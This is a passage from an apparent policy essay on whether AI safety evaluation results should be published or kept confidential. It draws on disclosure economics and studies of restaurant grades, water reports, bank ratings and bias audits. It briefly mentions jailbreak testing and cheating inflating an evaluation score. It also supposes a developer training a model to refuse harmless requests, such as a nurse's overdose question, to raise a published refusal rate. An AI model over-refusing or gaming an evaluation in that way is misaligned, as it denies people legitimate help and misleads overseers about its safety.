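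The example changes if the seller can spend 40 to repair a product worth 0, making it worth 100. Under the disclosure law, a seller who tests has a good product half the time and pays for a repair the other half. The seller's average return is 80, or 70 after the cost of the test. Selling untested still brings 50, and repairing without testing brings 60. The seller therefore tests, even though the law requires disclosing the result.

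Developers can often block a jailbreak once they know about it, so a duty to disclose might not discourage them from looking for jailbreaks, especially if they have time to fix them first. They have more to fear from tests that might reveal a dangerous tendency nobody knows how to remove. A disclosure rule is most likely to discourage those tests, and outsiders may need their results most.

Polinsky and Shavell's own model is more realistic than one in which a product is worth either 0 or 100, because firms face different testing costs, the possible harm varies continuously, and buyers use what they learn to decide whether to buy. A duty to disclose gives buyers everything that firms know, but fewer firms test. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which. They show that, if demand is linear,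 a firm under a duty to disclose gains only half of what a test is worth to society, so firms test too little. Letting firms withhold bad results increases their reward for testing and partly corrects this.

This argument for private safety results is weaker than it first appears. Firms still hide bad results, so the extra tests help buyers only when the results are good, by leading them to purchase safe products they would otherwise have avoided. With frontier models, the main worry is usually that people will use a dangerous system without knowing it.

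Economic models that favor mandatory disclosure often assume that the seller initially knows no more than the buyer. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* drops this assumption and finds that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best possible outcome. AI developers usually do know a lot about an AI model before any formal safety evaluation, because they have trained it and used it internally.

A government could avoid this problem by requiring the tests as well as the disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that disclosure should be mandatory if regulators can fully control what firms investigate, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. They give examples of how narrow testing rules can be. US rules require bicycle makers to test the brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. A required list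 of AI evaluations would probably have similar gaps, and developers who had to disclose their results would have little reason to run the missing tests.

### What a paid certifier reveals

If buyers can't check a seller's claims, an outside certifier can do it for them, but even a certifier that never lies or bends its rules may reveal little. In Lizzeri (1999), *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, a certifier without competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum standard, which can be so low that every seller passes.

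In the earlier example, sellers know their own quality, which is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Suppose a certifier offers to certify anyone who pays 49, and buyers assume that any product without a certificate is worth 0. Every seller then pays, because a certified product sells for 50, the average quality, and leaves its seller with 1 rather than 0. Since every seller has a certificate, buyers learn nothing from it, and the certifier takes nearly all the money.

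The certifier would earn far less by revealing each seller's exact quality. The fee would then work like the disclosure cost in the earlier example, and sellers with quality below twice the fee would not pay. The certifier would earn the most by charging 25, which half the sellers would pay, for an average of 12.5 across all sellers.

Something like this could happen with SOC 2 reports even if every auditor were honest. Once purchasing departments demand a report from every vendor, vendors will pay for one to avoid being the exception, however little information it contains. Real SOC 2 reports contain much more than a pass mark, but a customer who files one unread knows only that the vendor has it, much like the buyers in Lizzeri's model.

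Lizzeri finds that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models a seller who chooses a test that may produce no usable result. Buyers learn which test the seller chose only if the seller discloses the outcome. In this model, sellers tend to choose simple pass/fail tests that are too easy. A monopoly certifier sets a stricter standard than sellers would choose, though fewer sellers take its test. Prices become more informative if a regulator imposes a minimum standard. The two papers make different assumptions about what certifiers and sellers can choose, so neither shows that AI evaluators in general would become stricter if there were more of them.

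*Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2022) connects paid certification to Dye's problem of the uninformed seller. In the model, the certifier makes the most profit when some sellers get a result and others don't, so sellers with bad results can stay silent and pass as sellers who have none. A regulator who cared only about transparency would choose a less precise test than the certifier does.

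Pass/fail certificates are common in practice. According to *Coarse Grades*, certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory, which tests the safety of many household products, typically keep the exact results confidential. The voluntary US Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its actual energy use. One would expect this pattern if sellers prefer vague certificates, although a simple label is also easier for shoppers to use.

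Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue against having customers pay the certifier instead. In their model, a certifier has an incentive to keep the market opaque if buyers pay it, but not if sellers do. The model covers the certifier's incentive to create transparency, not the risk that an auditor might go easy on a client to keep its business.

### Why informed customers may not pay for a fix

Research on disclosure has mostly been about whether firms disclose, what they reveal and how. Jorgensen, Li and Melumad (2022), in *Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness*, point out that it has neglected firms' choice of audience. They study disclosure to investors, but the choice matters even more if a product can harm people who never buy it.

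Suppose a test finds a flaw in an AI model that would cost the developer $5 million to fix. The fix would prevent expected losses of $1 million to customers and $20 million to other people. It would save society $21 million, so the developer should make it. But if only the customers see the test report, even a complete and accurate one, they will pay up to $1 million more for the repaired model. The developer would lose at least $4 million by fixing the flaw, so it leaves the flaw in place.

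More detail in the report wouldn't help, because these customers already understand the flaw. They might still pay if concern for strangers or fear of bad publicity were worth another $4 million to them. The larger the share of the harm that falls on outsiders, the less effective a customer-only report is. Private assurance can work well for a model that leaks its customers' data, since most of the loss may fall on those customers, but each customer bears only a tiny part of the loss from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

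Publication doesn't automatically solve this either. If the $20 million is spread over 20 million people, each expects to lose one dollar, and hardly anyone will spend much time on the problem. The developer has to answer to someone who takes the outside loss into account. Supporters of private reporting can reply that liability, insurance or regulation would achieve this without requiring the developer to publish everything.

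Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, this makes disclosure rules irrelevant because customers know they will be compensated and the company sets its prices to reflect the risk. All the harm in their model falls on customers, but the same reasoning applies to harm to outsiders. A developer that expected to pay the full $21 million would spend $5 million to avoid it, regardless of who had seen the test result.

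However, courts would need to know that this model caused the harm, which is difficult if an attacker used several models and some ordinary software. In the example, the fix pays for itself only if the developer expects to pay at least a fifth of the outside losses. The developer also has to be able to pay. Suppose the $20 million represents a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $20 billion disaster, and the developer has $3 billion. It can't lose more than it has, so its expected payment to outsiders is only $3 million. Even with the $1 million from customers, the fix isn't worth its cost to the developer.

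Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if it took too little care. To decide that, a court has to know what the fix would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented, so it needs the evaluation results. The victims also have to suspect a flaw before they can sue, and they may never learn of one that the company disclosed only to customers.

An insurer that covers the developer's liability could charge a higher premium until the developer fixes the flaw. It would need to estimate how likely the harm is and how much the fix would reduce it, and it could use confidential test results to do this. It would have few past claims to base its estimates on, particularly for rare disasters. Liability insurance also covers only what the developer legally owes, so the insurer has no reason to charge for harm that courts can't trace to the model.

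A regulator can order the fix before anyone suffers harm or proves its cause. It needs staff who can judge the developer's answers, and it needs to know that the flaw exists, roughly what the repair costs and roughly how much damage it prevents. A confidential report could supply much of this information. But the regulator also needs a right to see the results, and Anthropic's refusal of a British safety test shows that it may not have one. If the public never saw any of the evidence, it would also have trouble telling a careful regulator from a lax one. Economists have studied what a supervisor should publish in such cases, mainly with models of bank stress tests.

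### How well the assumptions fit AI evaluations

Unraveling depends on buyers being able to verify what a seller discloses. A customer can verify some AI results, for example by running a published set of questions on the released model, but can't repeat a test on a version the developer never released or on one with the safeguards removed. Negative findings are also hard to verify. If testers report that they found no jailbreak, the customer can only ask how hard they tried and how skilled they are. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that a reputable independent body could attest to a firm's test results, and third-party evaluators can do this for AI, as long as they have enough access and can report what they find.

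Grossman also argues that a warranty can take the place of information about quality when quality is hard to verify. A buyer can't easily judge how well a car is built but can easily see that it has broken down, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns. Buyers should become suspicious of a seller who won't offer a full warranty. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate a hospital for each wrong drug dose its model recommends. This would work best for failures that are frequent and easy to trace. Customers would learn little from a warranty against a catastrophe, because the developer might go years without a claim and then be unable to pay.

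Buyers also have to understand what they read. Grossman limits the unraveling result to facts that are easy to communicate. His counterexample is a doctor whose research on ulcers might take four years of medical training to explain. Many AI evaluations are also hard to explain. For example, few customers would have known to ask whether METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4 counted successes that came from cheating. Large companies and governments can hire people who know to ask, but most other users can't.

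Some customers may not know that a danger exists, so they will draw no conclusion from a developer's silence about it. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, model a monopolist who sells to both aware and unaware consumers. The more unaware consumers there are, the less likely the firm is to disclose. It discloses more if it can inform the aware consumers without alerting the rest. This is another reason to expect confidential reports to tell expert customers more than public ones would. However, the firm is willing to tell them more because the other customers remain unaware.

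Finally, the seller must lose revenue by staying silent. It is enough that buyers can refuse to buy or insist on a lower price, which is why Grossman's result holds even for a monopolist. Customers choosing an AI model for the first time can often do this, since several companies offer capable ones. A customer that has already built its product around one model may find it expensive to leave. If moving would cost $2 million, the customer will put up with any flaw it expects to cost less than that, and the developer can ignore its complaints without losing its business. Switching also achieves little if the other developers disclose no more. The people outside the contract, who bear $20 million of the expected loss in the example, can't penalize silence this way because they aren't buying anything.

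## Studies of published grades and safety records

Researchers have used several natural experiments to study the effects of publishing safety results, comparing firms affected by a change in law or policy with similar firms that were not. In most cases, the firm and a regulator already had the results, so the studies give some idea of what publication adds when results are already shared privately. None compares publication with a confidential report to customers, which would be the closest match to SOC 2.

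### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to require restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window, starting in January 1998. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but diners had no easy way to see the results. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants that scored below 70 had to display the number instead of a letter.

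Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied inspection scores and tax records for 13,544 restaurants in Los Angeles County from 1996 to 1998. Each city in the county could decide when to make restaurants display their grade cards. Until then, restaurants received a card but didn't have to show it. Compulsory display raised scores by an average of 4.4 points, or 5.3%, from their level before the cards, and voluntary display raised them by 3.25 points. This looks a little like unraveling, since restaurants that could hide a bad grade improved about three-quarters as much as those that couldn't. But Jin and Leslie warn that restaurants in the voluntary cities may have been preparing for a compulsory rule.

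Diners also responded to the cards. Inspectors visited at random times, so restaurants still waiting for their first card served as a comparison group. Without cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't vary with its hygiene. Compulsory cards raised the revenue of A-grade restaurants by 5.7%, or about $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. B-grade restaurants gained 0.7% and C-grade restaurants lost 1%.

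The scores alone couldn't show that kitchens were cleaner, because inspectors might have become more lenient. A large number of restaurants now scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were probably ignoring occasional violations to keep restaurants from scoring 89. So they also looked at hospital admissions for food-related digestive illness, which fell 13.3% in Los Angeles in 1998 while rising 3.2% in the rest of California. Using their full model, which also included other digestive illnesses as a comparison, they estimated that compulsory cards reduced admissions for food-related illness by 20%.

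That number became influential. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the debates it identified. Ho and colleagues had accepted the finding themselves. While planning a trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, they realized that hospital admissions for these illnesses were so few and varied so much that even a 20% drop would be hard to detect. They then re-examined the Los Angeles case to see why a drop had been so easy to detect there.

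The reason seems to have been a salmonella outbreak caused by contaminated eggs, apparently from a single large ranch. The outbreak was one of the largest in California's history, was concentrated in the south of the state, and peaked around 1994 and 1995. Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995, so they covered the end of the outbreak but not the start. Neighboring Orange County had no restaurant grades, yet its salmonella rate fell 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues ran the original model as if the other southern counties had introduced grades in 1998, and they estimated an effect there as large as the one in Los Angeles. When they used those counties as the comparison group and corrected the model, the effect of grading disappeared.

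In their reply, Jin and Leslie maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California, but they agree that the decline was not significant relative to the other southern counties. They suggest that the Los Angeles rule may have improved hygiene nearby, for example if restaurant chains cleaned up all their branches. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found none. Salmonella rates were also already falling in 1996, which a rule from 1998 can't explain. The outbreak therefore seems the better explanation, although the corrected estimates are too imprecise to rule out a reduction of about 10%.

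Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. Published grades quite possibly changed how restaurants behaved and where people ate but did little to prevent the illnesses they targeted. Published AI safety scores could have the same problem, and it would be even harder to detect. Los Angeles had 300 to 430 hospital admissions for these illnesses a year, while researchers have no comparable count of AI catastrophes to check a score against.

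### Drinking-water reports

In 1996 Congress required US community water suppliers to give their customers an annual report on water quality that listed any violations of drinking-water standards. Suppliers already had to report violations to their state, so the law mainly extended this information to customers. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers had to mail the report.

In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) followed 517 Massachusetts water suppliers and compared those that had to mail the report with smaller ones that only had to make it available. The large suppliers had averaged about one violation every two years. In their research summary, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, they say that mailing cut these suppliers' violations by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

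A national follow-up by Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, used records from 46,900 suppliers. Suppliers with up to 500 customers only had to provide a report on request, while larger ones had to publish it, for example in a local newspaper. Baker and colleagues matched suppliers above and below this threshold that had similar water sources, ownership and past violations. Publication reduced health violations by about 33%, and the effect lasted for at least the four years they studied. Requiring suppliers to mail the report or post it online had a less certain effect, so the national study supports the idea that reports must be mailed to every customer less strongly than the Massachusetts study does.

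It isn't obvious why the suppliers improved. Nearly all are local monopolies, and households drink only around 3% of the water they use, so customers who switch to bottled water barely affect a supplier's revenue. Bennear and Olmstead first suspected political pressure. But the national study found the same response regardless of customers' income, education or politics, and Baker and colleagues now think it more likely that suppliers learned to prevent violations. Even the smallest suppliers had to prepare a report, though, so preparing one can't explain the difference. Perhaps managers tried harder once their failures might appear in the newspaper.

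These results matter for people who are affected by a product but can't put pressure on its seller by buying something else. Water suppliers improved when public disclosure became mandatory, even though most of their customers couldn't switch suppliers and, according to economic theory, should have had little influence.

### Mine-safety records and workplace press releases

The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, required US mining companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public, but the law brought them to new readers. A 2017 study by Christensen, Floyd and colleagues found that safety citations and injuries at these companies' mines each fell by about 11% relative to mines whose owners were not registered. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social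 Change*, describes a version of the study that covered 151 mine owners and found a 13% fall in injuries.

Investors seem to have noticed the reports. An early version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that a company lost an average of 0.39% of its value when it disclosed an imminent danger order, which inspectors issue when miners face an immediate threat of death or serious injury. Christensen and colleagues also found signs that the mines became less productive, as one would expect if managers slowed work to make it safer. However, the two groups of mines may have differed in other ways, since companies registered with the SEC tend to be larger and more visible.

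The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces US workplace-safety law. From 2009, it issued a press release to local media and trade publications whenever an employer's violations led to a fine of at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* (2020). Violations that led to fines just above and just below the cutoff were probably about equally bad, but usually only those above it led to a press release.

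Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to measure how a press release affected other workplaces. Those workplaces complied with the law much better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers wanted to avoid costly reactions from their workers, presumably such as demands for higher pay or a union. The effect may be weaker now because, as the American Economic Association points out in its summary of the research, unions and local news outlets have declined.

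A confidential report could hardly have deterred these other employers, since they wouldn't have known about it. Johnson's result suggests that publishing one AI developer's failure could also lead its competitors to check their own models. Most discussion of AI evaluations focuses instead on the developer whose model has the flaw.

### Heart surgery and how firms game a published measure

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on the results of coronary bypass surgery, in which surgeons route blood around blocked arteries. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) compared these states with the rest of the country, using national data from Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people. It found that hospitals and surgeons became more selective about whom they treated. One benefit was that more of the sicker patients went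 to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for complex cases, according to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*. But overall, care used more resources and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. The paper concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

A surgeon can lower a published death rate without becoming more skilled by turning away high-risk patients. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 patients who each have a 1% risk of dying and 20 who each have a 10% risk. On average, 2.8 of the 100 will die. If the surgeon turns away ten of the high-risk patients, the average falls to 1.8 deaths in 90 operations, or 2%. If those ten patients each have a 20% risk of dying without surgery, on average two of them will die instead of one, but the surgeon's published rate won't include those deaths.

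The publisher can adjust for risk by comparing actual deaths with the number predicted from patients' records. This helps, but a surgeon who examines a patient may notice things that aren't in the records. If the risk estimated from the records is 5% and the surgeon can see that it is really 10%, turning the patient away still improves the adjusted score. Dranove and colleagues avoided this problem by following all patients at risk for cardiac surgery, including those who never had an operation.

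Water suppliers can game their results by choosing when and where to take samples. Suppose a rule allows bacteria in at most 5% of a month's samples, and a supplier finds them in three out of 40, or 7.5%. If it takes 20 more samples from taps it expects to be clean, the share falls to 5% and the violation disappears, although the water is no safer. Earlier research detected strategic sampling in Massachusetts, but Baker and colleagues couldn't check for it nationally, so some of the 33% improvement may not be real. They also looked for evidence that suppliers were killing more bacteria by adding more disinfectant, which can create chemicals that may cause cancer, and found none.

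AI developers could improve their published scores in a similar way. A developer that publishes how often its model refuses dangerous requests could raise that rate by training the model to refuse anything that sounds dangerous, including a nurse's question about overdoses. The published score wouldn't count the nurse, just as the surgeon's doesn't count the patient who is turned away. Publishing a second score for unnecessary refusals would make this approach less attractive.

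Publicity seems to encourage both gaming and real improvement. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) reviews research on medical report cards and concludes that they improve quality and affect which patients get treated only when the public can see them. This supports confidential reporting when a measure is easy to game, but a developer that sees its results in private may also do less to improve. Confidentiality also doesn't prevent gaming when a sale depends on the result. Delve's critics, for example, allege that its clients bought clean SOC 2 reports without doing the compliance work.

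### Naming companies in a face-analysis audit

The best-known AI example is Gender Shades, a 2018 audit that published error rates for IBM, Microsoft and Face++ products that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. All three companies released updates in less than seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the products and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points.

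Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named, and found error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for darker-skinned women. This fits the idea that companies fix problems they are publicly blamed for in an audit. But the first audit didn't measure these two products, so they may have improved as well, from a worse starting point. The named companies may also have been working on updates before the audit.

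The auditors had some advantages that people who test current frontier models often lack. Each photograph had a label to check the answer against, so the error rate was easy to understand. The companies sold access to their products online, so the auditors didn't need a confidentiality agreement or anyone's permission to publish. They could also run the same photographs through every product, which made the results comparable.

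### New York City's bias-audit law

After the face-analysis audits, New York City tried to make public audits routine for another kind of AI. Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in 2021, covers automated tools that substantially help employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for race and gender bias every year and must post the results. They must also tell applicants that they use it. The city has enforced the law since July 2023, with fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

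For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices from 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because employers have a lot of discretion to decide that a tool isn't important enough to their hiring decisions for the law to apply. Outsiders can't tell an employer that reached this conclusion from one that ignored the law, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

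Employers posted few audits, and nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the share of the group it selects most often. If a tool passes 40% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8. In US employment law, a lower ratio is a common warning sign of discrimination. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, but employers with worse results also had more reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them. As in Dye's model, silence was so common that applicants could infer very little from it.

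Even the audits that employers posted had limited use for applicants. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes the same project, concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use them. A person who needs a job may also have little choice but to apply anyway.

The New York State Comptroller then examined how well the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was enforcing the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller, in a December 2025 audit, called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the department handled complaints and checked compliance. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, whereas the Comptroller's auditors found 17, according to RiskTemplate.

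According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI or didn't post an audit. Those are the employers that a disclosure law most needs to catch. Compliance may improve because the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

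### When publication changed behavior

The cases differ in who already had the information and in who could act on it after publication.

| Information | Who already had it | What publication added | Who probably responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant hygiene scores | Restaurants and the county | A grade in the window | Diners and restaurant owners |
| Drinking-water violations | Suppliers and the state | A published or mailed report | Suppliers' managers |
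| Mine-safety records | Anyone who looked them up | A copy in financial reports | Investors and mine owners |
| Large workplace-safety fines | Mainly the employer and OSHA | A press release | Other employers, wary of their workers |
| Face-analysis error rates | Perhaps the companies | A comparison that named them | The named companies |
| Bias audits of hiring tools | Employers and their auditors | A report on the employer's website | Hardly anyone |

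Putting the information where people would see it when making a decision helped. Mine owners improved when their records moved from one public place to another that investors read. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a similar change in San Francisco, where the review site Yelp began to show restaurants' hygiene scores. Diners' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones, and by a further 9% when Yelp added a warning message. A customer comparing AI models may never see a serious finding deep inside a long system card, even though the card is public.

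A simple measure gets more attention but leaves out more information. A letter grade suits restaurant hygiene because nearly all diners want the same thing. Leslie, one of the two economists who studied the Los Angeles grades, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that a report card for health insurers would work less well, since some customers want low prices and others want the best care at any price. AI models have an even wider range of customers, and a hospital, a bank and a software company would probably disagree about which failures should disqualify a model from an A.

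Results are also hard to compare if scorers apply different standards. Ho's other research found large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York and grade inflation in San Diego, according to the Transparency Policy Project. AI developers often run their own tests with their own harnesses, so their published scores may not be comparable either. Publishing the scores side by side would make that problem worse unless a single evaluator ran all the tests the same way.

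Finally, publication worked best where someone had ensured that the information existed. Los Angeles County inspected every restaurant whether or not its owner wanted a grade, and could close one that scored below 60 twice in a row. Water suppliers had to test their water, and government inspectors wrote the citations for mines and other workplaces. In their study, Bennear and Olmstead describe disclosure as a complement to regulation, not a replacement for it. New York City, by contrast, let employers decide whether they needed an audit and rarely checked. Gender Shades worked without a regulator only because its auditors could test the products themselves.

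## Confidential ratings and market discipline in banking and auditing

US bank supervisors examine every bank, grade it and forbid it to publish the grade. In 2009 they began publishing the results of stress tests on the largest banks. The US audit regulator publishes one part of its inspection reports and withholds another. Researchers have studied all three practices for years, often with access to the confidential results.

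### Why bank ratings are secret

Examiners visit a US bank about every 12 to 18 months to check its loans and question its managers. They grade it from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (CAMELS), and give it an overall grade on the same scale. *The Informational Advantage of Specialized Monitors* (DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues, 1998) explains that only a few top officials at the bank learn the grades, and that they are not allowed to tell employees, customers or investors. A bad grade can still raise the amount of capital the bank must hold, limit its activities and increase what it pays for deposit insurance.

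The grading criteria are public, but outsiders can't check how examiners apply them to a particular bank. Supervisors proposed new criteria in May 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), and their coordinating council, the FFIEC (2026), announced a final version on December 4. Under the May proposal, examiners would generally need to find a material financial risk before giving a bank's management a 3 or worse for weak risk controls. The supervisors acknowledged that managers might neglect controls that no longer affect their grade. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026), the OCC, which supervises national banks, will keep using the old criteria until it adopts the changes itself.

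Supervisors worry that publishing a bad grade could start a run. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can't repay everyone at once, and depositors who expect others to withdraw do best to withdraw first. A bank that might have recovered could then fail because its grade was published.

Publication could also make banks less honest with examiners, who rely on banks for much of their information. Prescott and Slivinski (2009), in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure*, point out that a struggling bank that is candid about its problems already has to deal with the supervisor. If the grade were public, the bank would also have to deal with the market's reaction, so it would have the strongest reason to hide its problems just when the supervisor most needed to know about them.

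Prescott and Slivinski add that secrecy fails unless banks must also keep their ratings secret. Otherwise, banks with good ratings would publish them and start the unraveling that Grossman and Milgrom described, so the law forbids banks from disclosing their ratings.

*Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), by the economists Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt, argues for disclosing more about bank examinations. Banks already have reasons to mislead examiners, so Mehran and Spatt would publish information that helps the market and raise the penalties for lying. This approach works less well for AI because an evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill cannot impose such penalties. The argument that confidentiality encourages candor is therefore stronger for AI evaluations than for bank examinations.

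Mehran and Spatt's main complaint is that secrecy hides slow supervision. Supervisors told them that examiners who fear being wrong sometimes wait several quarters to downgrade a bank that is clearly in poor condition. Mehran and Spatt also cite research in which regulators were nearly 44% less likely to take enforcement action against banks that lobby. Supervisors had struggled with Silicon Valley Bank for more than 18 months, but the public learned of its condition only when it collapsed in March 2023. Mehran and Spatt concede, though, that publishing the supervisors' assessments probably wouldn't have helped, because the assessments were inadequate.

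They regard the danger of runs as a myth. In 2024, for example, a leak revealed that 11 of 22 large banks had received a 3 for operational risk and governance, and no run followed. That is weak evidence about publishing individual grades, because the leak didn't name the banks and depositors couldn't tell which ones to withdraw from.

### What examiners know that markets don't

Berger and Davies (1998), in *The information content of bank examinations*, tested whether examiners learn anything investors don't already know. They used an event study, which estimates how much a share price should have moved given the wider market and treats the rest as a reaction to news. Their data covered banks listed on major exchanges from 1985 to 1989.

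Downgrades in a bank's examination grade tended to come before falls in its share price, while upgrades had no visible effect. Since the grades were secret, investors must have learned the bad news some other way. Berger and Davies found signs that some of it came from loan figures in the quarterly accounts banks published after an examination. Examiners can make a bank record its bad loans, so a secret examination can improve public information even if nobody leaks the grade.

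DeYoung and colleagues separated what examiners had learned privately from what anyone could have worked out from public accounts. They used the accounts of 1,079 national banks to predict each bank's grade, and the most likely grade was correct 79% of the time. If the accounts predicted an average grade of 2.2 and the examiner gave a 3, they counted the 0.8 difference as private bad news. They then looked at the extra interest that investors demanded on bonds issued by 61 parent companies between 1989 and 1995.

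An increase of one standard deviation in private bad news was associated with a rise of 0.28 percentage points in this extra interest, about 13% of its average level. Bad news from recent examinations also predicted increases up to nine months later. Good news had no predictive power, presumably because managers had already announced it. Outside AI evaluators may likewise add the most by reporting bad news, since developers have every reason to publish their good results themselves.

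*Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance* (Berger, Davies and Flannery, 2000) found that supervisors generally predicted changes in large banks' performance less accurately than share or bond prices did, except when they had recently inspected the bank.

This advantage fades quickly. Cole and Gunther (1998), in *Predicting Bank Failures*, compared CAMEL grades (the S came later) with forecasts based on public accounts. In their data from 1988 to 1992, the forecasts predicted failures better than the grades did once the grades were more than two quarters old, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Using CAMELS Ratings to Monitor Bank Conditions*. Hirtle and Lopez (1999), in *Supervisory information and the frequency of bank examinations*, found that examination findings stayed useful for 6 to 12 quarters. Both results can hold because an old grade can predict failure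 less well than fresh accounts and still add information to them. Hirtle and Lopez also found that the information went out of date faster for troubled banks, which outsiders most want to know about.

The best evidence that confidential ratings change behavior comes from *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), which studied 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, between 2005 and 2023. The Federal Reserve gives these companies a separate confidential rating. Earlier ratings and public data explained 70% to 80% of the variation in these ratings. When an examiner gave a rating one grade tougher than these data predicted, the company's assets fell by 5.9% and its capital ratio rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. Depositors and investors hadn't seen the rating, so most of the pressure probably came from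 the supervisor.

On-site examinations produced ratings that departed further from the predictions, mainly at companies without listed shares, as one would expect if examiners learn most from a visit when little public information exists. But Beyhaghi and colleagues also found that some examiners were consistently tougher than others. On average, examiners were most lenient during the global financial crisis and toughest in 2014, and they had become more lenient again before the bank failures of 2023. The researchers work for the Federal Reserve System and had access to the confidential ratings, without which outsiders could not have found this pattern.

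### What investors learned from published stress tests

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and whether its capital would cover the losses. In the spring of 2009, during the financial crisis, supervisors tested the 19 largest US banks and published each bank's results. Ten of them needed more capital, about $75 billion in total, and the government promised to supply what they couldn't raise from investors.

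Prescott and Slivinski defend secrecy for routine examinations, but they thought it made sense to publish the stress test results. The test was meant to restore confidence in the banks, which it could hardly do if the results were kept secret.

Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, economists at the New York Fed, found that investors had mostly worked out in advance which banks would need capital, but not how much. Banks whose shortfalls were larger than expected had worse share returns when the results came out. The economists conclude that the information helped calm the panic, but the government's promise of capital came at the same time and surely helped too.

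Supervisors published less detail from their next stress test two years later, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Should Regulators Reveal Information About Banks*, but have since made publication routine. In *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015) asked whether investors still learned anything from the results. A standard event study can miss investors' reactions. If one bank's shares rise 3% on good news and another's fall 3% on bad news, the average reaction is zero, even though investors responded to both. Flannery and colleagues therefore measured the size of each price movement, regardless of direction.

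By this measure, share prices moved significantly more than usual when the results came out, and investors traded more. The effect seemed larger for riskier banks and those with more debt. Flannery and colleagues also found no signs that investors had cut back on their own research because the Fed was doing it for them. In a follow-up, Hirtle, Kovner and Zeller concluded that the disclosures were still providing new information.

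Banks rarely fail published stress tests. The share-price data in *Regulatory stress testing and bank performance* (Ahnert et al.) include 361 passes and 31 fails. On average, the gains from the many passes outweighed the losses from the few fails, though a fail could hurt an individual bank badly. Ahnert et al. warn against reading too much into this comparison because there were so few fails.

These studies show that investors found the published results useful, but not that publication made banks safer. That is harder to measure because banks that do badly may also face dividend restrictions and other pressure from supervisors.

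### When publication does harm

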